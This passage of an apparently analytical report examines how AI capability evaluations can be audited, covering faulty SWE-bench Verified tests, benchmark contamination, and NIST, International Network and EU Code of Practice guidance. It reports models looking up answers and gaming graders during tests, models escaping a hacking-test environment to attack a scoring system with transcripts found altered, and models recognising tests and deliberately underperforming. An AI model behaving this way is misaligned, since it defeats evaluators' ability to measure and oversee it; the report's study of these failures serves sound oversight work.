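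- In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow. One test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.
- In 26 tasks the tests were too wide. One gold patch repaired three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.
- The other 7 had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark, and the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit may contain more faults.

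Eight months earlier, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) had put the share of faulty tasks at only 5–10%. Brand and Denain examined 40 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve and judged 14 (35%) invalid, although they were deliberately strict. The two reviews used different samples, so comparing them is not a clean test of whether reviewers agree. Still, an auditor who relied on Brand and Denain's review would have thought the benchmark much sounder than one who relied on the later review. Their organisation, Epoch AI, now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but its *SWE-bench Verified* page still cites the 5–10% estimate.

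Tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review AI-written repairs that had passed the automatic tests. As the title indicates, the maintainers would have rejected many of the repairs.

### Signs of memorisation

OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models for contamination on every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to try different prompts. A judge model rated how much each tested model recalled, and a second judge checked the cases of strong recall to make sure that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced parts of the gold patch or the task description for at least some tasks.

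Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. GPT-5.2 reproduced a two-line repair, but the prompt had already described most of what the repair should do. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word, but the comment was in the project's code before the repair, so the model could have quoted it without having seen the answer. The Gemini 3 Flash example is more convincing because the model was given only a task's identification number and reproduced details of the bug report and the exact change to the code. OpenAI did not publish a count of contaminated tasks or an estimate of how much they raised scores. It may also have had an interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better.

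### How the two faults interact

Tests that reject correct answers lower scores. Memorisation raises them, and a model that has memorised the gold patch can pass such a test when a better programmer would fail it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this parameter in a later version.

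In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to a comment on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*. It failed about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI had found faulty. It may have remembered the repairs or guessed what the tests required, or the faults may have been less serious than OpenAI thought. Anthropic tried to rule out memorisation with a filter. A Claude model estimated the probability that each repair came from memory, based on signs such as copied code and distinctive comments, according to *SWE-bench*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results. Mythos kept its lead over other models however strictly Anthropic set the filter. This is good evidence that Mythos was the better programmer, but the filter could miss cases where a model remembers only a parameter's name.

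An auditor should care most about faults that favour the developer's claim. In the earlier hacking test, the developer wants a score below 65%, so defective tests, which lower the score, matter more than contamination. If the tests for 16% of the 200 tasks rejected every correct answer, the model would have solved 120 of the 168 working tasks, or 71%.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its contamination check had found fewer and milder cases in that benchmark. In July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation because of defective tasks. By then the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

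OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which two groups reviewed. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true figure could be higher.

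The groups also disagreed about what was wrong. The engineers thought that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that let incomplete repairs pass, while the researchers and their agents put the figure at 4.1%. Tests that are too lenient raise scores and tests that are too strict lower them, so knowing how many tasks are broken isn't enough to correct a published score.

### Five types of contamination

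In August 2026, Angulo and colleagues proposed classifying contamination by the control it defeats. The table applies their five types to the hacking test.

| Type | Example | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data contain the tasks, perhaps reworded or translated | Keep the tasks out of the training data |
| Derivative | The tasks are private, but the testers based them on published accounts of real attacks | Control the sources, or write tasks that combine several |
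| Temporal | The model has to discover a software flaw that became public before its training ended | Use flaws that were still unknown at that point |
| Distributional | The tasks are new but follow a pattern the model has often practised | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details, and compare the scores |
| Acquired | The model finds a solution online during the test | Isolate the model and review its logs |

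A private test set prevents only direct contamination. It would not have saved SWE-bench Verified, because the bug reports and fixes were public before anyone turned them into a benchmark.

### Searching for overlaps and marking test files

The oldest control is to search the training data for text from the test. A common method is to look for any 13-word sequence that appears in both. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found such overlaps for 175 of the 450 items in its logic test. The original check had skipped the source of those items because the researchers assumed that nobody had used it for training. Removing those items changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points, depending on the version of the model.

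This search misses test items that have been reworded, and it can miss translated ones too. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level. Only someone with access to the training data can run the search.

Benchmark authors can make test files easier to find in training data by putting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can then exclude any document that contains the string, and a model that can reproduce it was probably trained on the files. OpenAI recommends strict filtering of this kind. But the method depends on developers' cooperation, and it fails once somebody copies a question without the string.

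### Private test sets

Testers can instead keep the questions secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the NIST centre formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Scale emphasised that models had never seen the questions.

Private sets have practical weaknesses in addition to derivative contamination. Testing a commercial developer's model sends the questions to the developer's servers, as with ARC Prize's semi-private games. Secrecy also makes defects harder to find. Epoch AI and OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its tasks were public. An auditor of a private benchmark needs confidential access to the questions or has to trust that its authors made fewer mistakes.

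### Twin tests

A twin test is a newly written set of questions that should match a public set in subject and difficulty, like the new questions that researchers used to check GSM8K. Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 public items and 72% of 500 fresh ones. The standard errors are about 1.8 and 2.0 percentage points, so the standard error of the gap is

√(1.8² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.7 points

The 8-point gap is about three standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 13.3 points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 0.3% of such comparisons.

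Ruling out chance does not prove contamination. The fresh items may be harder or have more defective tests, or the developer may have tuned its prompts on the public items without training on them. If the items come in related groups, the standard error is larger than 2.7 points.

To check whether the fresh items are harder, the tester could run an older model whose training ended before the public items appeared. If that model scores 50% on the public set and 44% on the fresh one, difficulty probably explains about 6 of the 8 points, and the remaining 2 could easily be chance. This check would be hard to run on SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain found that half of its bug reports date from 2020 or earlier, and a model old enough not to have seen them would solve almost nothing.

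The absence of a gap can also mislead. According to another page of the third-party summary, Anthropic found most of the items from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, in its training data, so it wrote 100 variants. Every model scored slightly higher on the variants than on the originals. This suggests that memorisation mattered little, but the variants may have been easier, and with only 100 of them, chance could hide a gap of several points. Anthropic left out its score on another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because equivalent variants were too hard to make.

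### Dated questions

Some benchmarks continually add new questions, so testers can score a model only on those published after its training ended. LiveCodeBench does this for programming problems. The method depends on the developer giving the right date, and a new question can still follow a familiar pattern. Each new model also makes more of the old questions unusable.

Comparing scores on questions from before and after a model's training cutoff has the same problem as a twin test, because the newer questions may differ in difficulty. Brand and Denain mention a related benchmark on which a model did better on bug reports from after its training than on earlier ones. The sample was small, and the newer tasks may have been easier.

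### Blind testing and NIST's programme

In blind testing, an outside organisation holds the data and runs the test, so the developer doesn't see the questions. NIST launched a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. In its road map, NIST (2026) invites some participants to contribute unpublished datasets and others to submit models. Participation is voluntary. NIST plans to expand the programme to hundreds of tests in four phases and to publish scores with measures of uncertainty.

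NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the three image-analysis tasks the programme began with. The tasks are to classify measurements of quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures (641 trials); to check whether software has correctly identified variants in a human genome (10,000 trials); and to decide whether video frames show a public safety event (3,000 trials).

In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for only one system, an unnamed open-source model from autumn 2025:

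| Test | Measure (lower is better) | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Mean squared error | 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| Genome variants | Average error rate | 0.561 | 0.549 to 0.572 |
| Public safety events | Weighted error cost | 0.069 | 0.031 to 0.104 |

If the genome measure is the simple average of the two kinds of error, as its name suggests, random guessing would score 0.5, so the model did slightly worse than that. Testing one example model can show that the system works, but not how well it would handle commercial models or how much contamination it prevents. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar performance on other data and tasks.

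### Answers found during the test

A model with tools can look up answers during a test, even if none of them were in its training data. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI used AI to search its old test logs for cheating. They distinguish solution contamination, where the model finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the scoring. On one benchmark, some models had found published solutions to hacking exercises. On another, some had looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to repair. CAISI found that solution contamination accounted for successes in well under 1% of the logs on each benchmark, but it treats these figures as lower bounds.

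Epoch AI prevents the simplest cases of this contamination on SWE-bench Verified by blocking network access and deleting project history from after the date of the bug report. These measures protect only Epoch's own runs. Angulo and colleagues argue that testers must report this kind of contamination with each score, because a benchmark's creators cannot rule it out in advance.

Isolation can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the attack targeted the scoring system. The investigators also found altered transcripts, so an auditor cannot rely on the model's own log to show that isolation held and needs someone to monitor the test environment's boundary separately.

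### What an auditor can establish

Without the training data, an auditor can sometimes show that a model was probably trained on a test item, but can't show that it wasn't. The auditor could give the model part of the item and ask for the rest. A long, accurate completion of a short excerpt is good evidence that the model was trained on the item, although *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites a paper whose title says that models "may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on".

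The auditor could also reword the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that when questions referred to their subject only indirectly, six models' average accuracy fell by 20 percentage points in law and in ethics. Indirect questions may be harder even for a model that has never seen the originals, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes asking the same question in separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised solution will stay the same while a reasoned one will vary. But a simple bug may have only one obvious fix, so a model could repeat the same solution without having memorised it.

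A repair that differs from the gold patch doesn't rule out contamination either. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little similarity between models' successful repairs and the gold patches, but acknowledges that this does not prove there was no memorisation.

Angulo and colleagues' disclosure form therefore accepts "unknown" as an answer for each type of contamination. A tester who gives that answer should say whether nobody outside the developer could know, nobody checked, or the information is confidential. Testers can usually investigate distributional and acquired contamination themselves, because they can alter the questions and read their own logs. For the other types, they often need the training data or a verified training end date. Few evaluators report this much. In the study, only 5% of the documents dealt fully with direct contamination, and none addressed all five types.

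More access would allow more checks. If the developer reveals the probabilities the model assigns to each word, an auditor can check whether they are suspiciously high for the test text. With the training data, the auditor can repeat the overlap search and look for the sources of the questions. Two auditors who use the same data and the same matching rule should find the same overlaps. They would still need assurance that the developer had handed over all the data, including data from later stages of training, and they could disagree about whether a reworded question counts as a match. Even a complete list of matches would not show how much they raised the score, so the auditor would still want a twin test.

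## Guidance from NIST and the International Network

An auditor can fault testers for skipping such checks only if an agreed document calls for them. Government bodies published three candidates in 2026. NIST issued a draft, AI 800-2, in January. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a list of agreed points in February and a longer guide in July. All three are voluntary and deal mainly with automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers.

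### Status and shared origins

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January and invited comments until 31 March. The draft contains nine practices. Two cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, four cover running the evaluation, and three cover analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds to these practices.

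NIST does not appear to have finalised the draft. In mid-November, NIST's list of AI news included AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, later documents in the same series, but no final AI 800-2. The Network's July guide also cites the draft. NIST has since renamed the centre that wrote the draft the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, FedScoop described the change as recent.

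The draft's status matters because the IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if a recognised expert body issued them through a transparent process. NIST is such a body, but it calls the draft's practices preliminary and does not plan to publish the comments it received.

The February list came out of a meeting that the NIST centre hosted in San Diego in December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives eight areas of consensus and five open questions. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the consensus reflects many of the centre's efforts, including the draft. The July guide also builds on the draft, so a practice that appears in all three documents has not been independently reviewed three times.

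### What recurs and what changed

| Practice | NIST draft (January) | Consensus list (February) | Network guide (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the objective before testing | Included | Included | Included, with a precise definition of the construct |
| Fit elicitation to the purpose | Included | Included | Included, with separate tuning and evaluation sets |
| Guard against contamination | Included | Not listed | Included |
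| Report uncertainty | Included | Included | Included |
| Use transcripts | Release them (an "emerging" practice) | Analyse them as a quality check | Keep them in full and read them |
| Qualify claims about the results | Included | Included for claims about real-world effects | Mostly left out, because interpretation is out of scope |
| Test AI agents | Included | Agreed in principle, but the method is open | Excluded |
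| Choose priorities on a small budget | Cost control is a design principle | Open | Open |

Three of the four candidate principles appear in some form in all three documents. The fourth, contamination, is missing only from the February list. The July guide covers uncertainty in a single sentence, in its section on debugging.

The July guide also drops the February consensus practices of testing across languages and cultures, describing each evaluation separately in a report, and making the main findings clear to non-specialists. It adds version labels, checks on automated graders, and a warning about models that recognise a test.

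The five questions left open in February were:

- whether to base evaluations on a theory of how a capability could lead to harm
- what to prioritise when resources are limited
- what information to share
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole AI systems and not just models

By July, Network members had published papers on three of these, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The French institute recommends starting from the decision the results will inform. The Canadian institute favours openness, except about sensitive material such as weapons-related datasets and ways to defeat safeguards. Singapore's paper discusses how to build realistic tests of whole systems.

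The July guide still calls prioritisation an open question. A developer that skipped a practice to save money could cite this in its defence, and an auditor would have no agreed minimum to hold the developer to.

### Five practices and possible audit findings

The July guide recommends practices but does not require them, so the developer or its client would first have to adopt them as audit criteria. Suppose the developer of the earlier hacking test has adopted them. Its model solved 60% of 200 tasks, and the policy limit is 65%.

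The guide recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with the test environment. It also recommends recording the model version, the provider, the relevant settings and the code's commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the code. An auditor could write that logs exist for only 188 of the 200 tasks and that, without a commit hash, nobody can establish which scoring script produced the 60%. Two auditors would almost certainly agree on both findings. However, the guide sets no retention period, so a developer could delete the logs after a month and still claim to have complied.

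Testers should also label each version of the evaluation. In the guide's example, `Evaluation_v1.0.0`, the first number changes with a significant redesign, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. An auditor could then object if a developer tested its old model on version 1.0.0 and its new one on version 1.2.0 but compared the scores without mentioning the difference. Even a change in the last number can matter, because fixing a script that rejects correct answers could change the score more than a redesign would.

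When no program can check an answer, testers often use a language model as a judge. The guide recommends validating the judge against human judgements on a representative sample, but specifies neither a sample size nor a minimum level of agreement. Suppose a judge marked the 200 hacking tasks and experts re-marked 50 of them, chosen at random. The experts agreed with the judge on 42 tasks (84%). The judge had wrongly passed three of the others and wrongly failed five. A simple form of prediction-powered inference, a technique the guide mentions, corrects the score by the judge's average error:

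60% + (5 − 3) / 50 = 64%

This correction has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so we cannot tell from the experts' marks whether the model solved more or less than 65% of the tasks. An auditor could report that the sample was too small for the claim. The auditor could also report, if the developer had published only the 84%, that the developer had not disclosed how many errors there were in each direction.

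When the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested how language models recommend homes to buyers, manual checks found invented content and prompt-template failures that the automated scoring had missed, according to its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA also warns that the judge model may be withdrawn. An auditor could then no longer repeat the scoring and would have to rely on the judge's logs, which the July guide recommends keeping.

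The guide also recommends documenting whether the model's safeguards were on or off, and justifying the choice. If 30 of the 80 failures in the hacking test were refusals, an auditor could report that the testers left the safeguards on without explaining why. Auditors would agree on whether the testers gave an explanation, but whether it is adequate depends on the claim the test is meant to support. A claim about the model's underlying skill needs a test with the safeguards off, while a claim about what ordinary customers can do may not.

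The fifth practice deals with faulty versions of a model. A provider may serve a degraded version, for example by reducing the precision of the model's numbers to save computing power. The guide recommends running the exploratory set, comparing the results with published scores and investigating any substantial discrepancy. But it suggests only two to five items for that set. If a fault cut the model's success rate from 60% to 40%, the model would still solve at least three out of five tasks about 32% of the time. An auditor could therefore report that the comparison was too weak to detect a serious fault, even if the testers had followed the guide exactly.

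### What the July guide excludes

The July guide is for outside evaluators who use existing evaluations, mostly tests of capability. It does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. It also excludes several types of test that support important claims about frontier models:

- Agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools or works through long tasks. SWE-bench Verified and METR's time horizons involve such tasks, as would a realistic hacking test.
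- Propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A developer would need one to claim that its model won't try to escape from a test environment.
- Human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people compared with, say, an internet search. They bear directly on claims that a model cannot help a novice make a weapon.
- Safeguard tests, in which testers try to get past a model's defences.

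Expert capability assessments and open-world evaluations, an emerging field, are out of scope too.

According to the guide, its practices apply to many agentic evaluations, but agents raise further questions about reliability, the software around the model and the isolation of the test environment. For those questions, it refers readers to the NIST draft and other work. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), the draft includes limits on an agent's resources, such as 500,000 weighted tokens of input and output.

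The July guide excludes interpretation, which is a bigger problem for an audit. The guide can help an auditor decide whether the 60% result is sound, but not whether it justifies going without extra safeguards. The NIST draft comes closer to addressing this because one of its practices is to report qualified claims. For frontier models, the July guide can therefore supply only some of the criteria an auditor needs.

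ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for designing custom evaluations, including evaluations of agents. On 24 November, NIST requested comments on a draft about uplift (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). UK AISI expects the Network's next guidance to emphasize agents.

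### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness occurs when a model detects that it is being tested, which may change its behavior. For example, an obviously fictional company in a hacking exercise might reveal the test. The model might then hide a dangerous skill, or behave better than it would with real users. The Network treats evaluation awareness as a challenge to external validity, because the same cues are unlikely to appear in real use.

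None of the four candidate principles mentions this threat. Testers could choose good tasks, record their elicitation, keep the answers secret and report a correct confidence interval, and the model could still have held back. Adding tasks would only narrow the interval around a score that is too low. An auditor who knew only the principle "measure what you claim to measure" might not think to check whether the model held back.

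If a model mentions that it may be in a test, the July guide recommends reporting this with the results and discussing how it might affect their validity. When there are too many transcripts to read, testers can use a language model to search them, after checking its accuracy against human labels.

An auditor could repeat the search. Suppose the auditor finds such remarks in 40 of the 200 hacking transcripts, and the model solved 20 of those 40 tasks (50%) and 100 of the other 160 (62.5%). The gap of 12.5 points has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it could be due to chance. Even a larger gap would not prove that the model held back, because the most artificial tasks may also be the hardest. Removing the cues and running the same tasks again would be more informative.

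Even if the search finds nothing, the model may have recognised the test without mentioning it. According to the Network, how to measure this is an open research question. As with contamination, an auditor can find evidence of the problem but cannot rule it out.

### Objections to the NIST draft

The Princeton researchers' main objection is that evaluations focus on accuracy and neglect reliability. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in over 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They divide reliability into four parts:

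- Consistency: the agent behaves the same way each time under the same conditions.
- Robustness: it copes with changes such as a reworded instruction.
- Predictability: it can recognise when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: its failures do little harm.

Two agents can have the same accuracy but differ greatly in consistency. Suppose both average 70%. If the first always fails the same 30% of tasks, a company can give those tasks to a person. If the second has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt, it will solve only about 17% of tasks on all five of five attempts, and the company cannot predict which attempts will fail.

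Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and newer models may differ. They want NIST to add reliability to the draft's design principles and make repeated runs a basic requirement. They think the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

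Their case is strongest for claims about everyday use. A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs it to get every refund right. But an attacker may need only one success, so a developer should not present inconsistency as evidence that its model is safe.

NFHA and 17 other civil society organisations object that the draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. They want evaluations in fields such as housing and lending to test for disparate treatment, where people from different protected groups get different answers to identical requests, and for disparate impact, where outcomes for those groups are unequal. They argue that even a well-run evaluation can miss the most important harms if its objectives are wrong.

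In the IAASB's terms, this is an objection about completeness. An auditor could easily test part of what they ask for by sending the same housing request several times, changing only the buyer's stated race, and comparing the recommendations. But whether a given evaluation has to cover discrimination is a question of law or policy, not of method.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to address evaluations used for certification, because their results increasingly inform regulatory compliance and insurance. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, so people who check those evaluations would probably need more specific requirements.

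NIST has not published a final version, so outsiders cannot tell which of these objections it accepts. The Network's July guide cites the Princeton group's paper on reliability, but only as further reading on agentic evaluations, which are outside the guide's scope.

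## Evaluation principles in the EU Code of Practice

Developers can legally ignore the NIST draft and the Network's guide, but the European Union's guidance on evaluation carries more weight because it explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers should do this.

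### Legal status

The European Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool that developers can use to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign it must still comply with the Act and show this in some other way. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

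The chairs were among the independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting. In their statement, published with the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model belongs to the class the chapter covers if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the chairs warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years.

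The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. According to *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024), the Act allows the Commission's AI Office to request information and to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The Office can also ask a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and in extreme cases the developer could face a fine. A weak evaluation could therefore have legal and financial consequences for a developer.

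### From four qualities to three

Paskov and colleagues wrote their working paper partly for the people drafting the Code. They proposed that evaluations should have four qualities:

- Internal validity: the result is true within the test setting and does not come from errors of method.
- External validity: the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. They treat construct validity as part of this.
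- Reproducibility: the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.
- Portability: other organisations can easily run the evaluation on their own systems.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) used all four, and its wording is close to theirs. It also proposed numerical targets, called key performance indicators (KPIs), which the drafters described as preliminary. None of these targets survived:

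| Subject | Target in the second draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 75% of evaluations show high internal and external validity | Required, with no measure |
| Reproducibility | Someone has reproduced 50% of the evaluations for the highest risk tier | Required, with third-party reproduction as one way to show it |
| Portability | 25% of evaluations are fully portable (0% for small companies) | Not mentioned |
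| Uncertainty | 100% of evaluations report it | Statistical significance and power appear among the examples |
| Elicitation | Engineering hours equal 75% of those on the largest internal non-safety project (33% for lower risk tiers) | State-of-the-art techniques required, with no target for hours |

Some of these targets were harder to audit than they looked. To check the first one, an auditor would have had to decide whether each evaluation was valid, and the percentage doesn't specify how to do that. A developer with 16 evaluations could also have met the target with four invalid ones, even if one of those was its only test of hacking skill. The target for elicitation was easier to check, but it was measured in hours, so a developer could have met it by giving engineers unproductive work.

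The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the KPIs. The drafters said only that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, as part of a wider effort to simplify the Code. Microsoft had asked for less prescriptive measures in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, but the drafters did not attribute the change to any particular comment.

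The target for uncertainty was worth keeping, because auditors can easily agree on whether a score has a margin of error. The final chapter requires a developer to send the AI Office a Model Report before release. The report must describe the evaluations, how the developer scored them and how it elicited the model's abilities, but the required contents do not include a margin of error for each score.

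Neither the chapter nor the chairs' statement explains why portability is missing. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), a later compilation of good practice, also covers only the other three qualities. Portability may have been omitted because a result can be sound even if nobody else can easily run the test. The chapter partly covers it under reproducibility, where it mentions public interfaces, technical standards and tools. But an auditor may still need the developer's systems and help to repeat an evaluation.

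### Strict definitions and optional evidence

Appendix 3.1 of the chapter requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which consists of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary explains these three terms. The requirement applies to the full risk assessment before release, but developers may use lighter tests at other times.

The Code defines internal validity strictly: results must be as accurate as is scientifically possible in the test setting and free from errors of method that could undermine them. But developers don't have to use any particular method to show this. The glossary gives eleven examples of how they "may" do so, including large enough samples, statistical tests, keeping test data out of training, repeated runs and close reading of transcripts.

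Suppose the developer of the earlier hacking test says that its result is internally valid because it used 200 tasks and ran each one several times, but it never searched for leaked solutions. An auditor cannot report that the developer skipped a required step, because the Code gives this search only as an example. The auditor would have to argue that the test does not meet the Code's definition of internal validity because a leak could undermine the result. The developer could correctly reply that a leak could only have raised the score, so the true score would be even further below the 65% limit. The auditor would need to understand contamination to know that this reply is correct.

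Developers may show external validity by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is. Paskov and colleagues also suggested clearly defining the risk and getting help from experts in the subject. The glossary's entry on external validity leaves out the definition of the risk, so a developer could describe every difference between its test network and a bank's without defining hacking skill. The auditor could still object under Measure 3.2, which requires evaluation methods appropriate for the risk.

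The Code's examples of evidence for reproducibility include successful peer review, reproduction by an independent third party, and secure release of data and code to the AI Office. These are very different kinds of evidence. Peer reviewers seldom rerun an experiment, so a favourable review is weak evidence that another team would get the same score.

Auditors also have to distinguish "including" from "e.g." and "such as". Under the glossary, "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires, whereas the other two introduce only examples. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to "include" open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a developer that ran only fixed benchmarks would fail a presence check.

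### "State of the art" as a moving duty

Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best at a given time. A developer therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors test the same way.

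The duty also becomes stricter as the field advances, even if the text stays the same. The appendix suggests adjusting computing power, rate limits, tools and the software around the model, and using prompt engineering and further training. It does not mention memory by name, although memory accounted for most of the difference between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores in September 2026. But these are only examples, so a developer that tests an agent today without considering its memory could still be in breach.

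This makes the clause durable but hard to audit. Two experts may disagree about where the forefront is, and some of the best techniques may be secret. The second draft had a more practical definition, which required a developer to match the best-known combination of techniques for the model or comparable ones, counting its own techniques and those that outsiders had documented and could reproduce. An auditor could have compared the developer's set-up with published work and internal records. The final chapter omits this definition, but an auditor could still use the comparison as evidence.

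An auditor should examine the original test and later updates to the Model Report separately, because evaluation methods improve. Suppose the hacking test used the best methods known in March, and in April someone publishes a better harness that raises the model's score from 60% to 75%. It would be unfair to fault the March test for missing a harness that did not yet exist, but the developer can no longer rely on the 60% to claim that the model is below 65%. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update its Model Report within a "reasonable amount of time" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Better evaluation methods are one example of such grounds. For its most capable models, the developer must also update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

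Appendix 3.2 also covers evaluation awareness, which the four candidate principles leave out. Developers must minimise the risk that a model deceives them during an evaluation, for instance by deliberately doing badly. Since nobody can yet measure this awareness reliably, two auditors could easily disagree about whether a developer had reduced the risk enough.

### Resources, outside evaluators and kinds of check

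Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Indicative qualifications include a relevant PhD, three years of relevant work or having designed a widely used evaluation. Teams must also have adequate time, computing power, staff and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards if appropriate.

Under Appendix 3.5, developers must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. A developer may skip this testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that already counts as safe under the chapter's rules. A developer may also skip it after searching early and failing to find anyone qualified, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

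The same appendix helps protect against contamination by barring developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external test runs in ways that undermine the evaluation's integrity, unless the evaluators expressly permit it. This makes it less risky to send private test questions to a developer's servers. An auditor could check the contract and the server settings, but proving that no copy exists would be harder.

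The clauses call for different kinds of check:

| Clause | Presence | Re-performance | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Rigour | The file describes the test environment and how it differs from real use | A second team repeats the evaluation with the same data, code and settings | Is the result a good enough guide to behaviour outside the test? |
| 3.2 Elicitation | The file lists the techniques used and the attackers considered | The auditor reruns the best set-up | Did the developer "minimise the risk of under-elicitation"? |
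| 3.4 Teams and resources | The team had at least 20 business days and access to a version with few safeguards | The auditor recounts the days from access records | Were the time, access and computing power enough for this test? |
| 3.5 Outside evaluators | An independent evaluator tested the model, or the developer documented its search for one | The auditor contacts evaluators who the developer says were unavailable | Did the evaluator know enough about this risk? |

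The most concrete number in Appendix 3.4, 20 business days, is not a firm minimum. The chapter says that at least this long is appropriate for most risks and methods. Rerunning an existing multiple-choice test might take less time, while designing a new test of whether a model helps people make weapons could take far more. If a team had only 12 days, the auditor could report the shortfall and ask for the reason, but could not treat it as an automatic breach.

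Re-performance depends on what the developer keeps and shares. The Model Report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show a reader what the test looks like, but not to check its quality. If 16% of the tasks were faulty, the share OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, five randomly chosen tasks would include no faulty ones about 42% of the time (0.84⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples, so developers have reason to keep their logs. Developers must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, whereas the Network's July guide sets no such period.

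### Auditing one clause

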